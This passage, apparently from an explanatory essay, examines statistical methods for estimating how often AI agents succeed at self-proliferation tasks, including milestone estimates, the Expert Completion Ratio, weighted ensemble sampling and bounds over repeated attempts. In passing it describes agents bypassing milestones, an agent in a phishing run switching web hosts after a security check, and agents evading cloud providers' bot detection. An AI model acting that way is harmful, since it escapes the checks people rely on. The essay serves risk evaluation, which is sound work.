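This study can't show whether self-proliferation tasks have such routes around their milestones. Its agents used OpenAI's models instead of Gemini, and none of its tasks involved acquiring money or setting up servers. The tasks were short, with fixed answers, and the team had picked them to suit the method. Open-ended tasks such as building a product probably offer more ways around a milestone, so I see no reason to expect smaller errors on them.

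### The task that started from bad states

Under strict grading, the estimate failed only for the Agent script task, and the cause was different. Just 7 of the 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions, and the runs at the second milestone had to continue from those solutions. The resulting estimate was 0.1%, while the measured rate was 1%, which fell outside even a 99.99% interval.

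The team then repeated the second milestone, starting from a human-written solution. This raised the estimate for the whole task to 4.3%, more than 40 times the first figure. Under the formula, the two estimates imply that the agent failed nearly all the runs that started from its own poor solutions and passed just over half of those that started from the human one.

The interval was too narrow because the formula treats the 100 later runs as independent, when they started from only seven saved runs, with about 14 later runs from each. Suppose one in seven of the agent's passes leaves a program good enough to build on. Seven saved runs would then include no such program 34% of the time, and repeating the second milestone thousands of times from those seven would not reveal that they were unrepresentative.

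This weakness is more severe in Google DeepMind's prepared states because each milestone had only one starting point and the credible bound did not account for how easy or hard it was to continue from that point.

Human-written solutions can push an estimate up or down, but the Agent script task is only weak evidence of an upward error, because its measured rate of 1% comes from one success in 100 runs. An agent with a true success rate of 4.3% would succeed at most once in 100 runs about 7% of the time. The task does clearly show how much the starting state matters, since that was the only difference between the two estimates.

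### Expert best-of-N on the same tasks

To test expert best-of-N, the team made three guided runs of each task and averaged the success rates they implied. The September paper reports 16 proposals at each step and the July post reports 10, but both report the same results.

The July post also proposed a replacement called the Expert Completion Ratio. The next table compares both methods with the success rates under outcome grading:

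| Task | Success rate, outcome grading | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace | 25% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Fibonacci square | 29% | 1.7% | 36.6% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 0.4% | 36.7% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| Double then double | 96% | 0.4% | 98.4% |
| Average of all ten | 58.2% | 3.0% | 40.5% |

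Expert best-of-N underestimated the success rate on every task, by factors from about 4 to more than 500. The estimates were too low even though the team left failed guided runs out of the average, which can only have raised them. On the task "Double then double", the one-bit minimum accounts for the whole error.

The expert-help estimates also put the tasks in nearly random order. Agent script, the hardest task, got a higher estimate than Double then double, the easiest. The rank correlation between these estimates and the true rates is about 0.07, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For the milestone estimates it is 0.95, so they ordered the tasks almost correctly even though they understated most of the rates. This is encouraging for using milestones to track progress, but it is less direct evidence about ranking successive models on the same task, which the study did not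 test.

Most of the test tasks were fairly easy for the agents, whereas Google DeepMind used expert best-of-N only for milestones that an agent had failed ten times. This put the method at a disadvantage, because its one-bit minimum causes the most error on easy steps. On Agent script, the one hard task, its estimate was too low by a factor of about 4. This was the method's smallest error, and much smaller than the milestone method's factor of 30. One task is too few to establish that the method works better on hard problems, but the result is consistent with how the weights behave.

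### The Expert Completion Ratio

The Expert Completion Ratio treats each message as a small milestone. At each step, the model proposes ten messages, and the evaluators keep the duplicates. The expert counts how many of the ten would make progress, then chooses the best one to continue. If seven would help, the step has an observed success rate of 70%. The evaluators combine these rates over the whole run using the same Bayesian method they use for milestones, which also gives an upper bound.

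This removes the penalty for trivial steps, but only because Højmark and colleagues replaced the uniform prior with a much weaker one, a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/50. With a uniform prior, the estimate for eight perfect steps would be only about 50%, the same as for eight perfect milestones. The weaker prior gives 99.8% for each step, which multiplies out to the 98.4% in the table for all eight.

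The new method was far more accurate than expert best-of-N. Its average error was 20 percentage points, compared with 55 for expert best-of-N and 14 for milestones. None of its estimates was off by more than a factor of about 4, and their rank correlation with the true rates was 0.77, even though the team counted unfinished runs as 0% instead of leaving them out. But its estimates were still too low on eight of the ten tasks. Its advantage over milestones is that it works on tasks that don't divide neatly into steps.

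It depends on two doubtful assumptions, which push the estimate in opposite directions.

One assumption behind the estimates is that a message the expert rejects can never lead to success. Suppose that at each step 70% of the agent's messages make progress, and the rest produce an error that the agent notices and repairs nine times out of ten. The agent then has a 97% chance of completing each step and about a 74% chance of completing ten, but the method would estimate the chance of completing ten at around 3%. The post points out that this underestimate gets worse as models become better at correcting their own mistakes.

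The method also assumes that every message that makes progress leaves the agent equally well placed for the next step. Because the expert continues with the best message, its estimated success rates for later steps may be too high. Suppose five of the ten messages at the first step help. After the best one, the agent has a 90% chance of completing the task, but after each of the other four it has only a 20% chance. The method would estimate 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, when the real success rate is 17%.

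The method also takes more expert time, since an expert has to judge all ten proposals at every step instead of stopping at the first good one. It also can't measure very small chances of success at a single step. If only one proposal in a thousand would help, a sample of ten will almost never include one.

Højmark and colleagues did not recommend the new method for safety decisions. They wrote that, apart from complete runs, none of the methods they studied could reliably estimate or bound the success rate on realistic tasks. The September paper leaves out the Expert Completion Ratio and points instead to the literature on rare events.

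### Methods that could avoid the bias

Højmark and colleagues suggest weighted ensemble sampling and a related technique from physics for rare events in systems that change over time. Weighted ensemble sampling is especially promising here because it could use milestones without assuming that they are necessary.

Suppose evaluators start 100 runs of the Bitcoin wallet task, each with a weight of 1/100. After a while they pause, and find that four agents have created a wallet and 96 have not. They copy some runs and drop others at random until each group has 50:

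| Group | Total weight | Runs after copying | Weight of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet created | 4% | 50 | 0.08% |
| No wallet yet | 96% | 50 | 1.92% |

The runs then continue to the end. If ten runs from the first group succeed, they add 0.8% to the estimate. If one run from the second group also succeeds, perhaps by writing a script that needs no wallet software, it adds another 1.92%, bringing the estimated success rate to 2.7%. The milestone method would have multiplied 4% by 20% and reported 0.8%, because it doesn't count the run that succeeded by another route.

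Liu and colleagues prove that, for text generated by a language model, this kind of estimate is correct on average however the evaluators form the groups. A badly chosen milestone would therefore make the estimate less precise, but not consistently too low. The loss of precision can be large. In one of their tests, a small model wrote a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. With the best grouping, the method needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling, but with random groups it needed more than five times as many. A single run with a large weight can also change the result a lot, so evaluators would have to repeat the whole procedure to see how much the estimates vary.

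Evaluators can also broaden the definition of success after sampling. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity score at which a story counted, which made the event more than six times as common, and reusing their existing samples. Their best estimates stayed within 2% of the reference value, while two methods that steer the model toward a chosen event gave estimates about 60% too low. Agent evaluators face a similar situation when they discover that a run succeeded in a way they had not thought of.

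Importance sampling, the correct version of what expert best-of-N attempts, has also advanced. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) changes a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweights the results to match the original model. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* changes the model's weights instead, and can estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one group of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computing needed to train the altered model.

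The same work tested a rival approach, from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which explores possible outputs by making small changes to existing text. The approach found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Small changes may never lead from an ordinary output to a very different one that contains the event.

Long agent runs would be harder for importance sampling than these short texts. The weight of a run is a product over all its tokens, so small differences between the original and altered models compound. If the altered model makes each token 1% more probable, a run of 10,000 tokens becomes about 10^43 times as probable, and the evaluators have to correct for that factor. Weighted ensemble sampling avoids this correction because the original model writes every token.

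All of these results concern text, mostly single responses to a prompt. No published study appears to have used the techniques to estimate how often an agent completes a long task. The closest work is *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026), which saves an agent's conversation with a simulated user partway through and starts new branches from there. With agents based on GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method found more failures for the same number of tokens than starting every conversation from the beginning. But it doesn't estimate how often the agent would ordinarily fail, and the share of branches that fail isn't that rate because the branching points are chosen deliberately.

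The ten tasks that Højmark and colleagues used would be a good first test of weighted ensemble sampling on agents because their success rates are already known and their files are easy to copy. The test would also need harder tasks, with success rates of perhaps 1 in 1,000, so that success is rare enough to make the method useful but common enough to check with several thousand complete runs.

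## What an all-failure record says about repeated attempts

The published bound of 1 in 2,700 on Implement paper applies to a single attempt, but an agent in use can try again. If its true success rate were 1 in 2,700 and attempts were independent, an agent would have a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in 27 attempts, 31% in 1,000 and 63% in 2,700. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes the same problem for language models in general. Developers test a model on far fewer queries than it will answer after release, so a behavior that never appeared in testing can still appear in use. The paper proposes measuring how the highest risks in a test grow with the number of queries, for example using 1,000 test queries to forecast a deployment of 100,000. Forty runs that all fail don't provide a trend to use in such a forecast.

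The risk also depends on how much progress the agent keeps after a failure. In October 2026, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyzed the forty failures on Implement paper, ten at each of four milestones. They found with 97.5% confidence that an agent's chance of completing the task stays below 1% across as many as 169 attempts if each failure erases all progress (full reset), but across only 10 if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed (full retention).

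### What counts as an attempt

Both numbers count step attempts. A step attempt is one try at one milestone and can include many commands. Each of the evaluators' forty runs was a step attempt. A complete trial starts at the first milestone and ends at the first failure or when the task is done. An agent that passes two milestones and fails the third has made three step attempts but one complete trial. The limit under full reset is 166 complete trials.

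An attempt at a milestone in deployment also has to be comparable to a test run. If a supervisor stopped each stuck agent after an hour during testing, an agent that works on the same milestone for ten hours in deployment has had roughly ten attempts, even if it is logged as one.

### If every failure erases all progress

As with the confidence limit for a single trial, the calculation allows any success rates that would produce forty failures in a row at least 1 time in 40, and looks for the highest risk among them. If all four milestones have the same rate p, the highest such rate satisfies

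(1 − p)^40 = 1/40,

so p = 1 − 40^(−1/40), or about 8.8%. An agent with this rate passes all four milestones without a failure with probability 0.0881^4, about 1 in 16,600.

Under full reset, the agent has to pass the four milestones in a row, like someone flipping a biased coin until it lands heads four times running. In B step attempts, the successful run of four can end at attempt 4, at attempt 5 and so on up to attempt B, which makes B − 3 possible places. The chance of completing the task can't exceed the sum of their probabilities:

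P(completion) ≤ (B − 3) × 0.0881^4.

With 169 attempts there are 166 places, and the sum is just under 1%. One more attempt takes it just over.

This sum is slightly too high because it includes some places where a clean pass could not have started. An agent that passes the first milestone and fails the second uses two attempts before it can start again. At these rates, the average pass takes about 1.1 attempts. Allowing for this raises the limit to 185. At 186, an agent with four equal rates would exceed 1%.

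Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues needed a computer to prove the limit of 185, because some unequal success rates give a slightly higher chance of finishing than equal ones. An agent with a rate of 8.3% at the first milestone and about 9% at the others has a 0.998% chance of finishing in 185 attempts, compared with 0.995% for equal rates. This is probably because more passes fail at the first milestone, so failed passes use fewer attempts. Their program divided the possible rates into about 1.3 million small regions and verified that the chance of finishing stays below 1% in each.

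### If the agent keeps its progress

Under full retention, the agent needs four successes in total, with any number of failures between them. The chance of at least four successes in B attempts is

P(completion) = Σ C(B, j) p^j (1 − p)^(B − j), for j from 4 to B,

where C(B, j) is the number of ways to choose which j attempts succeed. At the limiting rate of 8.8%, this is 0.8% for ten attempts and 1.2% for eleven. The limit is therefore ten, and since four of those have to succeed, the agent can fail only six times. Equal rates are the worst case here, so this result needs no computer search.

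The next table gives the chance that an agent with an 8.8% success rate at every milestone completes the task:

| Step attempts | Every failure erases all progress | All progress kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.006% | 0.006% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 11 | 0.04% | 1.2% |
| 40 | 0.2% | 47% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 98% |
| 185 | 1.0% | more than 99.9% |

An agent with only four attempts must succeed every time to finish, so it makes no difference how much progress a failure erases. With forty attempts, the number of runs the evaluators made, an agent that keeps its progress after a failure finishes almost half the time.

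When p is very small and the agent makes many attempts, but too few to make completion likely, the risk is roughly Bp^4 under full reset and (Bp)^4/24 under full retention. Doubling the number of attempts then roughly doubles the risk under full reset and multiplies it by about sixteen under full retention.

Many tasks will fall between these extremes, with some progress saved and some lost. Suppose the agent saves its work after the second milestone and returns there after any later failure. It then needs to get through each half of the task once without failing. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' formula counts (B − 2)(B − 3)/2 possible pairs of places where those two runs can end. The risk stays below 1% with 20 attempts, which give 153 pairs, but not with 21, which give 171. A single checkpoint cuts the limit from 169 attempts to about 20, and a second cuts it to about 12.

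More testing raises the limit much faster under full reset:

| Runs at each of four milestones, all failed | Limit if every failure erases all progress | Limit if all progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Covering 1,000 step attempts would take 16 failed runs at each milestone under full reset, but about 1,120 under full retention. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues estimate that covering a million attempts with a maximum risk of 1 in 10,000 would take about 1,200 runs in total under full reset and 16 million under full retention. Evaluators can't realistically run enough tests to cover a long deployment under full retention.

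### What survives a failure in practice

Self-proliferation tasks mostly resemble the case in which the agent keeps its progress. Kinniment and colleagues asked agents to set up GPT-J, an open language model, on a cloud server, which meant configuring the server, installing the software the model depends on and writing some simple code. If the code crashes, the server keeps running and the software stays installed. In the phishing run, a security check deterred the agent from using one web host, and it tried another without having to write its fake login page again. This kind of persistence is part of Kinniment and colleagues' definition of the threat.

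The same is true of the Implement paper task, where code from earlier milestones stays on the disk when a later milestone fails. A limit of 10 is therefore more realistic than 169 for the task that produced the record.

Some failures erase progress. A cloud provider may close the agent's account and delete its server, or the money for rent may run out. One of Kinniment and colleagues' scaffolds dropped the earliest actions from the model's text when it grew too long, so the agent could lose track of its own files even though they still existed. Other failures leave the agent worse off than before, for example with a half-installed package that blocks the next attempt. These setbacks don't invalidate the limit of 10, because the calculation only requires that the agent's chances never rise above the tested rates.

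Developers have commercial reasons to build agents that keep their progress. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) compared restarting a task from the first step with restoring a saved checkpoint, in 72 runs with scripted failures at steps 2, 4 and 8. Agents that restarted needed 2, 4 and 8 extra attempts, respectively, while all 36 runs that restored a checkpoint recovered the saved state exactly. The same feature would make an agent better at completing a dangerous task.

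A company that runs an agent on its own machines could delete the agent's files and memory after every failed session. This would work only if the agent couldn't save anything elsewhere, since one surviving checkpoint is enough to lower the limit to about 20.

The limit also applies to all attempts together, not to each agent separately. Suppose a user starts a hundred agents, each of which makes ten step attempts and has a 0.8% chance of finishing. If the agents succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one finishes is 56%.

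### Why the confidence limit differs from the credible bound

For a single complete trial, the forty failures give a confidence limit of 1 in 16,600, whereas the published credible bound is 1 in 2,700. The difference comes from the priors. With four uniform priors, the probability that the success rate is above 1 in 2,700 is 95.5% before any run. Forty failures reduce it to 2.5%, which makes 1 in 2,700 the 97.5% credible bound.

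The confidence limit uses no prior. The procedure guarantees only that the limit will be too low at most 2.5% of the time, whatever the true rates are.

This does not mean there is a 97.5% probability that the true rate is below 1 in 16,600. Someone who started with the four uniform priors would still put about 17% probability on a higher rate after seeing the forty failures. The credible bound does give a probability for this agent, but only for someone who accepts the priors.

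Neither the credible bound nor the confidence limit is always more cautious. The credible bound is slightly lower than the confidence limit for ten failures at a single milestone, but about six times higher for forty failures across four milestones.

The confidence guarantee also holds only if evaluators fix the number of runs and the decision rule in advance. The rule in the reanalysis gives a limit only if every run fails, so evaluators would have needed a different calculation if one of the forty had succeeded.

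Google DeepMind's evaluators didn't claim any guarantee for repeated attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present their reanalysis as a conditional calculation, not as a finding about Gemini, and they don't compare their limits with the published bound.

### Whether the tests cap what happens in deployment

The main condition is that at each milestone, whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of passing on its next attempt in deployment is no higher than its chance from the prepared state in testing. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the forty runs don't test it. The agent can change its approach, remember earlier attempts and take advice from a user, as long as its chance of passing stays within that limit. The assumption could fail if the agent had a better scaffold in deployment, or if the prepared state suited it less well than its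 own work would.

The agent also must not skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route. Højmark and colleagues found that agents did this often enough to make milestone estimates too low.

An agent that learns from its mistakes could exceed the calculated limits without taking a new route. Suppose it passes each milestone 8.8% of the time on the first attempt, but half the time on the second, after reading the error message. It then has a 54% chance of passing a milestone within two attempts and at least an 8.8% chance of passing all four within eight, compared with a calculated limit of only 0.8% for ten attempts. Google DeepMind's tests would not have revealed this ability to learn if each run started from the prepared state with no memory of the previous failure.

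The evidence is mixed on whether agents improve when they retry. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) argues that they often get worse, because a failed attempt stays in the text the model reads and misleads it. One commercial coding agent solved 76.1% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, whereas three independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. In Yang's model, a failure lowers the success rate of the next attempt to 11.3%. But Yang chose that number to reproduce the 81.2%, so the fit doesn't confirm the explanation.

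The problems may differ in difficulty, so that mostly hard ones remain after the first attempt. Yang accepts this explanation for two other agents that started fresh on each attempt. One solved 33.2% of problems on the first attempt and 49.5% within five. The expected figure within five would be 86.7% if every attempt had an independent 33.2% chance of success.

*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) avoids this difficulty by restarting failed agents from the same puzzle board, with or without memory of the failure. In one experiment, three models made 18 retries under each condition. They repeated the original failure in 12 retries with their history cleared, 16 with it kept, and 15 with a written account of what had gone wrong. Memory brought no clear benefit, but the sample was small, and an agent may learn less from a failed move in a visual puzzle than from an installation program's error message.

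Evaluators can test for some effects of history with recordings of an agent's runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits such recordings to a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current state. It then adds the previous state and checks whether the fit improves enough to justify the more complex model. If so, the agent's history matters. The method has worked on controlled simulations so far. Applying it here would require runs that continued after a failure and sometimes succeeded.

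### When successes share a hidden cause

The limits can fail even if the average success rate at each milestone is correct, because successes are linked. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two milestones where one hidden factor determines the outcome of every attempt. With probability r the factor is favorable and every attempt succeeds; otherwise every attempt fails.

Suppose the milestones are opening an account with a cloud provider and renting a server from it, and the hidden factor is whether the provider's security system flags the agent as a bot. If the agent escapes detection 8.8% of the time, its pass rate r on each milestone, tested from a fresh start, is 8.8%. Multiplying the rates gives r², or about 0.8%, for completing both in two attempts. The real chance is r, or 8.8%, because an agent that has opened an account has a 100% chance of getting the server, which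 violates the ceiling.

With four milestones, the same kind of factor would raise the chance of completing a single trial from 1 in 16,600 to 8.8%, or nearly 1,500 times as high. If the factor varies independently from one test run to the next, the probability that all forty runs fail is 2.5%, the same as with four independent rates of 8.8%, so the forty failures don't make either explanation more plausible than the other. The 8.8% chance is close to the 9.2% limit that Bishop and Povyakalo's formula gives when successes may be linked in any way.

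However, a fixed hidden factor also makes repeated attempts less useful. If the provider has flagged the agent, another hundred attempts won't help, so the risk stays at 8.8% until something changes, such as the provider or the agent's network address. The risk from an agent with independent chances and saved progress would pass 8.8% at 20 step attempts.

Hidden causes can also make the test results themselves less informative. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) treats repeated attempts at one problem as a cluster and uses a standard formula from survey statistics. If the correlation between attempts is ρ, then n attempts carry about as much information as

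n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten runs count as fewer than two. In the extreme case, a broken browser tool or a blocked network address could make all ten runs at a milestone fail together, so that they count as one. If this happened separately at each of the four milestones, the confidence limit for a complete trial would rise from 1 in 16,600 to about 13%.

Evaluators can let some runs continue through several milestones to see whether agents that pass one are more likely to pass the next. They would have learned nothing from this on the "Implement paper" task, because neither Gemini model passed any of its milestones.
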